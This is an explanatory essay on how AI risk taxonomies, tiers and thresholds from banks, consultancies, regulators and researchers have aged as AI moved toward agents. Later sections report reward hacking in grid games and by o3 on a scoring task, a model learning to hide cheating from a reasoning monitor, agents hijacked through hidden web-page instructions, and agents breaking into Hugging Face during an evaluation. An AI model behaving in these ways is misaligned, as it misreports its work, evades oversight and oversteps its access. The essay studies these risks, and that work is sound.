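# How AI risk classification schemes have aged as capabilities changed

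## What an AI risk classification sorts, and how it goes out of date

An AI risk classification scheme is any published system that sorts the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), or AI systems themselves, into named groups. Legislatures write such schemes into law, companies adopt them as internal policy, and researchers use them to map what can go wrong. There are a great many. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a public database, draws more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classifications. Each of the 74 organises its concepts differently, as Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, point out. (Their employer, Eticas, audits AI systems and publishes a scheme of its own.)

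People design risk classification schemes around the AI that exists at the time. For example, a bank may still use a risk list it wrote for software that scored loan applicants, even though its software now also writes and sends refusal letters. Whether the old list is still adequate depends on what it was meant to do.

### What the categories decide

An AI risk classification often determines which legal duties apply. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, providers of "high-risk" systems must meet requirements on data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Most of these requirements don't apply to other systems, so the definition of "high-risk" can make a large difference to a provider's costs.

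Categories also set the scope of testing. Galdon Clavell and colleagues would have an auditor examine a CV-screening tool for bias, privacy, governance and transparency. For a self-driving vehicle, they would add reliability, security and the risks of autonomous action. An auditor working from a list of categories will probably not look for anything it omits.

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) traces many of the existing general taxonomies to the need to label AI incidents in public databases. These labels affect how many incidents are counted. One classification the paper describes separates harm that happened (a "harm event") from harm that could reasonably have happened (a "harm issue"). Two databases covering the same year could report different numbers of incidents if one recorded only harm events and the other recorded both.

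Some schemes also record who is responsible for a risk. *Astra* (2026), a taxonomy of AI safety risks, includes a field for the responsible entity. It assigns a deliberately harmful deepfake to the end user and a failure that comes from the design to "the AI System". A system cannot pay a fine or repair itself, so somebody still has to decide which company is responsible for the failure.

### Taxonomies, tiers and thresholds

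A *risk taxonomy* sorts risks by kind, such as bias, privacy or misuse, without ranking them. The MIT repository, for example, has seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. A *risk tier* is a ranked class of systems or models, with stricter duties for higher classes. The EU AI Act bans some practices outright and regulates a high-risk class below them.

A threshold is a line on a scale, and crossing it triggers a duty or a review. Some thresholds use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a *general-purpose AI model*, one that can do many different tasks and go into many different products, carries *systemic risk* if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Systemic risk here means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Other thresholds are *capability thresholds*, stated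 levels of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to added safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon.

Taxonomies, tiers and thresholds overlap, because a threshold often determines which tier a system belongs to. Some are easier to revise than others. A research group can add an entry to its taxonomy in an afternoon, whereas moving a system between legal tiers may require amending the law. A numerical threshold gives the clearest classification, provided the number still measures something that matters.

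Schemes also divide AI risks differently. Galdon Clavell and colleagues matched their taxonomy to 18 outside frameworks in a *crosswalk*, a table that pairs the categories of one scheme with those of another, and found four arrangements. To compare them, suppose a customer-service chatbot reveals one customer's home address to another.

Suppose an AI system reveals someone's address. Schemes that sort risks by kind of harm, such as the MIT repository and the generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards institute, put this leak under privacy. IBM's AI Risk Atlas sorts largely by stage of the system's life and puts the leak with risks that surface in a model's output. The framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, sorts by source, so anyone classifying the leak must first know its cause. The model may have memorised the address in training, or the application around it may have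 supplied the wrong customer's file. The principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, sort by ethical commitment, and the leak breaches the one on privacy.

These ways of sorting risks are all valid, and each suits different users. A developer can act on a stage, an auditor can plan around a kind of harm, and governments that disagree about details can still endorse a principle. But schemes that sort risks differently are hard to match. Galdon Clavell and colleagues match their scheme to the Chinese one only at the level of whole categories, because the finer divisions do not correspond.

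Schemes also differ in their *unit of classification*, the thing they sort, and this difference causes much of the trouble later. The unit may be an application (a CV screener), an output (a paragraph of text), a model, an agent or an organisation. The EU AI Act bases most of its high-risk classification on *intended purpose*, the use that a provider declares for a system, so it mainly sorts applications. Its compute threshold, however, applies to models. ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard, applies to organisations, so a company can satisfy it by having sound processes, regardless of what any one of its systems does.

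The unit of classification affects which part of a harm a scheme covers. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes three layers that Weidinger and colleagues proposed in 2023: the system's technical capability, its interaction with people, and its wider effect on society. At the capability layer, a false claim about a medicine is a model error. The harm to a patient depends on whether the patient believes the claim, and the harm to public health depends on how many patients read it. A test of the model alone can measure the error rate but will miss most of the effects on patients and public health.

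### Five ways a scheme ages

In 2018, the only AI at the hypothetical bank described earlier is a program that scores loan applications. The bank lists four risks: bias, privacy, error and lack of explanation. This list is sensible for that program.

A classification goes out of date most obviously when a risk appears that has no category. In 2023 fraudsters start cloning customers' voices to get past the bank's telephone security check. All four entries cover harm from the bank's own software, but the fraudsters are using someone else's. The fraud team knows about the attacks, but they are missing from the AI risk report.

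**Sorting the wrong unit** is harder to notice because every category may still look sound. The bank reviews AI one application at a time. It licenses a general-purpose model for drafting emails and rates that use as low-risk. Within a year, staff are using the same model to summarise loan files and suggest refusals. Bias is still on the list, but no one checks for it because the bank has reviewed the model only for drafting emails.

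A **threshold can stop tracking danger** even when everyone follows it. For example, a bank might require a committee to review any model with more than ten billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Two years later, a model half that size can do everything larger models did before, but it goes into service without review. Under the same rule, the committee spends its meetings on a large but harmless translation model.

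Categories also **disappear or merge**. Suppose the bank folds "lack of explanation" into "customer communication". It now counts complaints about unexplained refusals together with complaints about rude emails, so nobody can tell whether complaints about unexplained refusals have risen since 2018. Merging is still often the right decision. Eticas has retired one category, seven sub-groups and 25 subcategories from its taxonomy, but it keeps the old identifiers as working redirects, so findings under old labels can still be traced. More information is lost when a publisher keeps no such record.

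By contrast, a *durable category* is one that later schemes keep with substantially the same meaning. A surviving name doesn't by itself show that a category is durable, because the meaning may have changed. "Privacy" in the bank's 2018 list meant careless handling of applicants' records. If a later list uses the word for a model that reproduces its training data, someone has to judge whether the old category has broadened or a new one is using the same name.

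Finally, a category may have a name but **no test**. In 2025 the bank adds "loss of control over AI agents". Its auditors have no procedure for this, so each year they accurately report "no issues found" without having tested for any. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that almost all existing taxonomies name risks without showing how to measure them. An audit firm has a commercial interest in saying so, but their example is a good one. They took published benchmark results on whether GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, would reveal email addresses it had seen earlier in a conversation. When the prompt included no examples of a model disclosing such data, it revealed the addresses in 0% of trials. The rate was 51% after one example and 84% after three. An entry that reads "privacy" is compatible with all three figures, so a developer could quote whichever was convenient.

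These failures need different repairs. Adding categories doesn't fix a scheme that sorts the wrong unit, and may make matters worse by making the scheme look up to date. A better test doesn't fix a threshold if the models that need the test never reach that threshold.

### What changed in AI

Most of the AI that organisations used up to about 2019 made predictions. It took in data on a case and returned a score, a label or a forecast, such as the chance that a borrower would default or whether two photographs showed the same face. A person or a fixed rule then usually acted on the result. Since each system did one job, it made sense to sort systems by application, and error and unfairness in that job were the natural concerns.

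From 2020 the leading systems generated text and then images. OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and ChatGPT brought text generation to a mass audience in November 2022. A system's output could now be harmful in itself, for example if it contained an insult, a fabricated fact or dangerous instructions. A single model could also be used in thousands of products made by people its developer had never met.

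AI agents came into wider use from 2024. An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with limited human supervision. It might search files, write and run a program, read the error message and try again. Its actions now create risk as well as its words. For example, an agent with permission to delete files can interpret an instruction too broadly and delete the wrong ones. The earlier kinds of AI are still in use, such as those banks use to score loans, so a scheme in 2026 has to cover all three kinds.

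How far agents have come is easier to say than it used to be, thanks to a measure from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In the standard version the curve is logistic in the logarithm of that time:

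p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here t is the human time, and a and b are numbers that METR fits for each agent. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which p(t) is one half, which happens where b·log t equals a. It describes how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR originally estimated that GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019 and that GPT-3.5 had reached 36 seconds by 2022. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, at about 50 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve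 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

METR's estimate rose about fourteenfold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, in about a year, though the individual figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the task set contained few tasks long enough to challenge it, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable. METR had also enlarged the task set between the two measurements, so they were not based on exactly the same tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the abilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast and were getting harder to measure.

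Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and thirty minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. This makes the progress up to early 2025 somewhat less impressive, but does little to discount later progress, which was beyond the thirty-minute mark.

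The more serious limits for risk classification come from the tasks themselves. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who set the human times had little background on them, much like new hires. Performance drops on messier work. A 50% success rate would be poor for an employee, but it may be enough for an attacker who can easily try again. The horizon measures ability, mainly at software, while the danger also depends on what access the agent has and who is directing it. Even so, a category for "AI agents" written in early 2025 described systems that could do about an hour of a programmer's work, and a year later the same category covered systems that could do about a working day and a half.

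## Company risk lists of the late 2010s

Most companies that bought AI in the late 2010s bought software for one narrow job. *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, released by the accounting and consulting firm PwC in July 2019, gives examples such as fraud detection, the vetting of CVs and loan applications, and chatbots for customers' simple questions. PwC's earlier *Responsible AI* (2017) mentions a National Health Service pilot that predicted which outpatients would miss appointments. Outside the large technology companies, much of the work was still in the lab in 2017.

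The consultancies PwC and McKinsey wrote their lists of AI risks partly to win clients, so the lists are better evidence of what advisers told companies to worry about than of which risks mattered most. McKinsey's *At #1* (2019) ranks the firm's article on AI risks as its most popular analytics piece of the year.

### The bank guidance behind the lists

Banks had been managing such risks for years. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on "model risk". Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's letter number. In that letter the Federal Reserve defined a model as a method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates.

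A third bank regulator, the FDIC (2024), also publishes the guidance. Under it, a model has three components. In a credit scorer, the input component takes in an applicant's income and repayment history. The processing component turns them into an estimated chance of default, and the reporting component shows that estimate to a loan officer as a score.

A bank can validate a tool like this because it eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. If the scorer gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, about 40 should default. If 90 do, the bank knows the scorer is wrong, and by how much. Regulators call this comparison outcomes analysis. Validators also ask whether the design and data make sense, and they keep monitoring the model after launch because customers and markets change.

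On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept the same approach to validation and the idea of a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates. But they narrowed the definition to "complex" methods, which excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to determine the controls for those through their general risk management.

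The exclusion makes sense, because outcomes analysis doesn't work well on a system that drafts letters. No later event shows whether a letter was correct, as a default does for a score. But the exclusion also meant that the new guidance did not cover the kinds of AI that were changing fastest. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the same day, the OCC said only that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of these systems. Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026) reports that by the summer examiners were already asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations.

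That autumn the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that covers generative AI and agents. It calls them "Super Intelligence", following an executive order of October 2026, but the term covers everything US law previously called artificial intelligence and doesn't imply superhuman ability. The framework suggests classifying a system by what could happen if it fails, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

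Software that only follows rules would not count as a model under the April guidance. In effect, the OCC now classifies these systems by their use of AI and the authority that comes with that use, rather than by their method of calculation. It still tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category. For example, a bank should record an agent's mistaken payment as operational risk and a bad automated loan decision as credit risk.

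### PwC's six categories

PwC's list, which went well beyond banking, sorted AI risks into six categories. The categories and their entries appear on an undated web page, *Artificial Intelligence you can trust*. PwC published a revised version, *AI you can trust*, in July 2021.

| Category | Original web list | July 2021 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Errors; bias; opaqueness; unstable performance; lack of a feedback process | Errors; bias and discrimination; opaqueness and lack of interpretability; unstable performance |
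| Security | Cyber intrusion; privacy; open-source software; adversarial attacks | Adversarial attacks; cyber intrusion and privacy; open-source software |
| Control | AI going "rogue"; inability to control malevolent AI | Too little human agency; failure to detect rogue AI or unintended effects; unclear accountability |
| Economic | Job displacement; concentration of power in one or a few companies; liability | Job displacement; greater inequality; concentration of power in one or a few companies |
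| Societal | Spread of autonomous weapons; an "intelligence divide" | Misinformation and manipulation; an "intelligence divide"; surveillance and warfare |
| Ethical (2021: Enterprise) | Misaligned values | Reputation; financial performance; legal and compliance risks; discrimination; misaligned values |

(An adversarial attack feeds a model inputs designed to fool it, such as a stop sign altered so that a car reads it as a speed limit.)

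The categories date from 2019, when they appeared with slightly different entries in PwC's *Gaining National Competitive Advantage through Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a paper on government strategy. Those entries already included "Inability to detect/control rogue AI". The web page is probably a little later, since it advertises a toolkit that PwC launched in July 2019. PwC Singapore's page, *AI you can trust*, still carried the original list in August 2026, with no date and no mention that PwC had rewritten the control category five years earlier.

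PwC also used "control" for quite different things. On the web page, it introduces the category by saying that AI, like any technology, should have organisation-wide oversight, but the two entries below are about rogue and malevolent AI. In the strategy paper, PwC explains control risk mainly as people being unable to take over from semi-autonomous vehicles, heavy machinery, drones and robots, and also warns that autonomous systems may interact with one another in unexpected ways.

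In *With AI's great power comes great responsibility* (2019), PwC's Indian firm gave the idea of control yet another meaning. Its main example under "Controlling AI" is a fraud in which criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and took more than €200,000. The AI worked as the criminals wanted. A company would need a different defence against each of these problems, such as an emergency stop for a drone or a call-back procedure for a suspicious payment request, but readers cannot tell from the word "control" alone which problem PwC meant.

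### The five dimensions of the 2019 guide

PwC's guide of July 2019 instead lists five dimensions for companies to work on: governance; ethics and regulation; interpretability and explainability; robustness and security; and bias and fairness. It has no heading for control. The closest item is a question under governance about which controls a company needs "to track performance and pinpoint problems". These controls are checks, like those in accounting, and have little to do with a system that resists or escapes human direction.

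PwC put both schemes on the same web page. The six categories list things that can go wrong, and the five dimensions describe work that a company can do or pay PwC to help with. Performance risks lead fairly directly to work on bias, explanation and robustness, but rogue AI has no obvious place among the dimensions. The guide mentions autonomous weapons and even "mass annihilation", but its dimensions are mostly about ordinary business software.

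PwC released the guide with results from a May and June 2019 survey of about 250 executives. *Leaders Need to Take Responsibility for, and Action on, Responsible AI Practices* (2019), a PwC press release, gives the fullest account of the results. Only 20% of respondents had clearly defined processes for identifying AI risks. More than 60% relied on their developers or on informal processes, or had no documented procedures. 56% would find it difficult to explain the cause if their AI did something wrong, and only 25% said they would prioritise the ethical implications of an AI system before implementing it.

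In the same survey, 39% of respondents who had applied AI at scale were only "somewhat" sure they knew how to stop it if it went wrong. The Indian paper draws on a larger survey from May to September of that year, with nearly 1,000 responses. PwC found that 65% of respondents worldwide were not confident they could detect and shut down a malfunctioning AI system, compared with 81% in India.

These results are executives' opinions of their own companies, collected by PwC, which sells services to address such problems. Nobody checked whether the executives who were confident they could shut down an AI system could actually do so. Still, executives had little obvious reason to exaggerate their ignorance. The results suggest that many companies were using AI before they had a reliable way to detect its failures.

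### McKinsey's sources of risk

McKinsey started from causes. McKinsey Quarterly's *Confronting the risks of artificial intelligence*, from April 2019, describes five "pain points" that can give rise to AI risks:

- **Data difficulties:** a hospital removes a patient's name from one part of a medical record but leaves it in the doctor's notes.
- **Technology troubles:** a financial institution's compliance software misses trading problems because its data feeds no longer include every customer trade.
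- **Security snags:** fraudsters combine seemingly harmless marketing, health and financial data to create false identities.
- **Models misbehaving:** a model combines postcodes with income data and ends up discriminating against a protected group.
- **Interaction issues:** the operator of a heavy machine is looking elsewhere when the system needs overruling.

McKinsey's interactive exhibit, *Where AI risks arise and how to control for them*, lists 15 risks across five stages, from conceiving a system to using it. McKinsey gives examples of the risks and suggests controls for most of them. One risk is unrepresentative data, as when a recruitment model is trained only on applications from a single university. For this, McKinsey recommends rules for choosing training data and tests of which factors drive the model's results. For a chatbot that picks up offensive language on social media, it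 recommends tests on data from outside the training sample and regular checks for degradation.

Much of this comes directly from bank practice. Back-testing, independent review and tiers based on a model's importance would be familiar to anyone who had worked under SR 11-7. McKinsey's two main case studies are also about banks, and both banks relied at least partly on existing risk procedures. One wanted to see how a machine-learning model made its decisions, so it banned the more complex and opaque types. It lost some predictive power but could check the simpler models for bias more easily.

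A biased loan scorer shows how the three schemes differ. PwC would class the problem as a performance risk. McKinsey would look for a cause, such as a group missing from the training data. The bank regulators' outcomes analysis might miss the problem, since a scorer can predict defaults accurately overall and still treat some applicants unfairly, though banks are also subject to separate laws against discrimination in lending. PwC's list is the broadest of the three, but McKinsey's gives a risk manager more to act on.

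### What the lists took for granted

All three schemes assume that a model stays roughly the same after someone has checked it, though they allow for decay. PwC warned in its guide that AI processes may be "dynamic and adaptive", and McKinsey wanted companies to watch for fraud models that become less effective as criminals change tactics. A fraud model that decays still has the same task, but a general-purpose model can take on a new one when an employee types a different request, with no change to the model.

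They also assume **a known use**. McKinsey's controls begin with a list of approved uses and a review of what each model is for. A company can do this for a CV screener, but it is much harder for a writing assistant that thousands of employees use as they please. McKinsey anticipated part of this problem, warning that suppliers were adding AI features to ordinary business software "with little fanfare", so a company that had never bought AI might be using it anyway. That warning has aged better than most of the list, because general-purpose models later spread through companies in much the same way.

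**A person usually acts on the output.** One bank McKinsey describes identified cases in which a loan officer or relationship manager had to review a recommendation before the customer saw it. The employee might know of a death in the family that made the offer inappropriate. McKinsey recognised that this safeguard can fail. Its exhibit includes a loan officer who doesn't override a wrong decision, or who overrides a good one out of bias. In both cases, a person can step in between the recommendation and the action. If an agent has permission to make payments by itself, a person may have no chance to step in before it acts.

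PwC and McKinsey discussed systems that act by themselves, but mostly physical machines such as self-driving cars. Neither considered in any detail an office program with its own access to email, files and bank accounts.

The last assumption is that **harm to the firm matters most**. The bank regulators make it, and McKinsey largely does too. In SR 26-2, regulators define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. McKinsey mentions patients and consumers, but its list of challenges for organisations includes reputational damage, lost revenue and criminal investigation, and it excludes widespread job losses from its scope.

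PwC is a partial exception. Its strategy paper ranks social, ethical and economic risks above performance, control and security, and argues that technical work should serve society, but that paper was about what governments should do. When PwC revised the list for businesses in 2021, it renamed the "ethical" category "enterprise" and put reputation and financial performance at the top of it. PwC explained, fairly, that all the categories were "inherently ethical", but the revision left misaligned values at the bottom of a list of threats to the company.

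### Whether "rogue AI" was foresight

PwC named rogue AI as a risk about five years before agents came into wider use. The entry looks prescient, but it is unclear how a company could have used it in 2019.

Suppose the hypothetical bank had adopted PwC's list that year, when its only AI was a program that scored loan applications. The web list included "risk of AI going 'rogue'" but didn't describe what a rogue system would do, how to test for one or how to stop it. The bank's risk manager would sensibly have marked this entry "not applicable", and nothing in it would have prompted the bank to reconsider when it gave an agent access to customer accounts in 2025.

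PwC had been more specific in its 2017 paper, which recommended that companies be able to detect "rogue" components, correct them and, if that failed, shut them down without taking down the whole platform. It also proposed hard limits, such as a maximum transaction value for a trading algorithm, and a "behaviour inhibitor" that could override a chatbot about to break a regulation or use inappropriate language. A company could apply all of these controls to an AI agent today.

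In 2017, "rogue" described only a faulty part of a larger system, like a trading program that places orders far too large. Such a part is fairly simple to shut down once someone notices the fault. By 2019 the word appeared next to "malevolent AI", a much more alarming idea, and the web list no longer included the controls. Researchers had by then described specific ways for a system to go wrong, none of which were on PwC's list. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted.

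PwC deserves credit for seeing that companies would need limits and an off switch, which it proposed nine years before US examiners were asking banks about kill switches. Its "rogue" entry deserves much less credit, because it didn't distinguish a malfunction from a system that pursues the wrong goal, and these call for different tests. The 2021 revision was somewhat more useful, because a company can check whether a person is able to intervene and who is accountable. In PwC's own surveys, most respondents doubted that they could detect a malfunctioning system and shut it down, even though the typical system then did little more than produce a score. That finding was a better warning than either version of the list.

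## Researchers' risk lists, 2016 to 2019

While consultancies wrote about loan scoring and CV vetting, AI researchers listed the dangers of systems that few companies yet owned, such as robots that learn by trial and error and software that improves itself. They wrote mainly for other researchers and for governments. Their lists explain how failures happen in more detail than the consultancies' lists do, but give less help to managers who have to deal with them.

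### Yampolskiy's grid

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorted dangerous AI systems by when they became dangerous and what made them so. Two timings and four causes give eight cells, which he filled with examples like these:

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A military builds a robot soldier | Designers give a system goals that conflict with human values | Astronomers extract an AI from an alien signal | A system improves itself and starts to pursue its own goals |
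| After deployment | Hackers reverse a medical system's goal, so it tries to cause cancer | A system mishears a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | A system passes every test for years while waiting to take over |

Yampolskiy thought deliberate malice was the most important cause, because someone who wants a dangerous AI can build in all the other faults too. He also accepted that many problems fit several cells and that the two timings become harder to tell apart once a system can modify itself.

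Some of the examples are far-fetched, but the grid doesn't depend on any particular technology, so little in it has gone out of date. Attackers now hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in web pages, which fits under "on purpose, after deployment". Yampolskiy also expected off-the-shelf AI to which a user would "just add goals", a fair description of a modern agent. But a developer can't tell from the grid what to test. It is more useful for sorting risks that other people have found, and MIT's *The AI risk repository* (2024) used it as a starting point for classifying causes.

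### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately. They limited themselves to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Many of their examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. They grouped five problems by where the design goes wrong and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

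Two of the problems come from a wrong objective. **Negative side effects** occur when the objective leaves out something that matters. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its way. Its designers can add a penalty for broken vases, but they can't list everything else it might damage. They could instead penalise any change to the room, measured as the distance between the room's present state and its starting state. The robot might then try to stop people from changing the room. A better baseline is the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing, although "nothing" is hard to define for a robot already carrying something heavy.

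In **reward hacking**, the system earns reward without doing what its designer intended. If the cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes to clean. If a designer notices that clean offices use more bleach and rewards bleach use, the robot may pour bleach down the drain.

**Scalable oversight** is the problem of supervising a system when people can judge its work but lack the time or money to do so often. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object. In training, its designers may have to rely on a sign of success that is easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. One proposal was to show the system its true reward on a small share of attempts and let it learn which of these signs predict that reward.

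The last two problems can arise even with the right objective. **Safe exploration** is the problem of keeping a system from doing damage while it learns. The robot can reasonably try different ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. **Distributional shift** occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those it trained on. A robot that learned its job in factories may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash somebody's pet with soap.

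In distributional shift, a model trains on cases from one distribution, p₀, and then works on cases from another, p\*. If the mix of inputs x has changed but the link between x and the correct answer y has not, then p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x), and developers can correct for the change by weighting each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x).

Suppose 10% of a bank's past loan applicants were under 25, but 50% of its new ones are. Each young applicant in the old data counts five times, and each older one about 0.56 times. This works only if young people still repay as they used to, and the bank can't check that until the new loans fall due. Amodei and colleagues therefore also wanted models to recognise when they were performing badly, so they could act cautiously or ask for help.

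### The five problems ten years later

In 2017 a team at DeepMind turned problems like these into nine small games on a grid. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote the games as text and gave them to four language models. They showed the models the grid and the available moves but did not explain the rules or the goal. In games about wrong objectives, each model received an "observed" reward, while the researchers kept a hidden score of how well it did what the designers wanted.

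Reward hacking still occurs. In one game, the player should water tomatoes but can also step on a square that makes every tomato look watered, much like the robot switching off its camera. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden score. This isn't very strong evidence, since 13.3 is about a quarter of the maximum and nobody had told the model the game's purpose. In another game, one model's hidden score rose from −9 to 22 when it was told its goal, though another model scored 48 without being told.

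Real tasks provide better evidence. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3, when asked to write a faster program, found the answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned that instead. Further training may not help, since the gap between observed and hidden scores widened when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the games' rewards.

**Oversight** has become more pressing as models take on longer and more specialised work. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker model to monitor a stronger one. The weaker model caught much more cheating when it could read the stronger model's written reasoning than when it could see only the actions. But when the researchers heavily penalised the stronger model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention.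 A weaker supervisor can help, but developers may make it ineffective by training the stronger model against it.

The term "side effects" still means what it did in 2016. In one grid game, the player has to push a box out of the way, and the quickest route leaves the box where nobody can move it back. All four models played the game well but did some avoidable damage, losing between six and ten points on the hidden score, out of a maximum of about 45.

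The meaning of **distributional shift** has broadened. The original version is still a problem. In a game where the lava moves after the model has seen the layout, all four models scored below zero on average, against a maximum of about 40. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also counts changes to the external tools an agent uses and out-of-date information in its stored memory. An agent's actions can also change its environment, which makes the 2016 correction harder to apply because the new distribution p\* then depends partly on those actions.

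Safe exploration has become less of a concern, at least in its original form. The models nearly solved the game that tests it, probably because they had read enough about water and lava to avoid both without trying them. Developers also do most trial-and-error training in simulations or on isolated computers. Testing can still cause harm, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, but this had little to do with random experimentation.

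*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes the other four problems almost unchanged in its main list of agent risks. It replaces safe exploration with safe interruptibility, which is whether a system lets people stop it. Interruptibility is hard to test. In the grid game for it, one of Çağatan and Zhao's models got an excellent score because it misidentified the "interrupt" square as an object to collect and moved straight into it.

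### Did it help to write about agents?

The 2016 list may have lasted because Amodei and colleagues were thinking about agents, while companies were thinking about software that makes predictions. The researchers expected AI systems to become more autonomous. They argued that a system that only makes recommendations can usually do limited harm, whereas one with direct control can cause harm that people may be unable to correct.

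But the explanation doesn't fit all five problems. Safe exploration is most closely tied to reinforcement learning, and it has aged worst. Distributional shift affects predictors just as much, and the experiments proposed for it in 2016 were mostly about speech recognition. PwC also had autonomous systems in mind when it listed "rogue AI", but that entry was of little use.

The 2016 list also stayed relevant because developers changed how they train language models. GPT-3, from 2020, learned by predicting text and had no reward to hack. Developers later added reinforcement learning, first using people's ratings of answers and then tasks with automatically checkable results, and models began to hack those rewards. If developers had used only text prediction, the list would probably look much more dated.

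The problems that held up best probably did so because they describe how a failure happens. Any system that learns from a score, whether a robot or a language model, can exploit a difference between the score and what people want. PwC's "rogue AI" entry did not describe how a failure would happen.

Describing a risk well did not solve it, however. Tong and colleagues tested 22 models and found that nearly all did well on harmful content, such as hate speech and dangerous instructions, but much worse on risky behaviour by agents. They suggest that developers are better at preventing harmful content because researchers defined those risks earliest. That can't be the whole reason, because reward hacking and side effects were on a well-known list years before chatbots reached the public. Developers have probably made more progress on content because they had millions of users who would notice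 an offensive answer.

### The 2018 forecasts of malicious use

Amodei and Yampolskiy were both among the 26 authors of a report on deliberate attacks, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018). It covered AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and sorted threats by what an attacker would harm:

- **Digital security:** computer systems and data, for example through automated hacking or personalised scam emails.
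- **Physical security:** people and infrastructure, for example through attacks with autonomous drones.
- **Political security:** public debate and freedom from repression, for example through fake videos of leaders or automated surveillance.

Brundage and colleagues argued mainly that AI would lower the cost of attacks. Fraudsters can send a generic scam email to millions of people, but few will fall for it. A message that mentions the victim's colleagues and hobbies works better but takes skilled labour to prepare. If AI does this work, attackers can send tailored messages to many people. The researchers expected AI to make existing attacks more common, allow some new ones, and make attacks more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

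*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in early 2018, identified no publicly documented AI-based attack. The first of its digital forecasts came true quickly, with the 2019 voice-cloning fraud that PwC's Indian firm described. It also suggested that chatbots might eventually impersonate people in video chats. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. Automated hacking took longer. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations, a few of which succeeded.

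The political forecasts were right about the kind of attack but less clearly right about its effect. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender, but it was crude and viewers quickly recognised it as false. The physical forecasts have the least evidence to support them. Cheap drones have become a major weapon, above all in Ukraine, but people have steered most of them, whereas the main concern in the report was that AI would let one person or a small group attack on a large scale.

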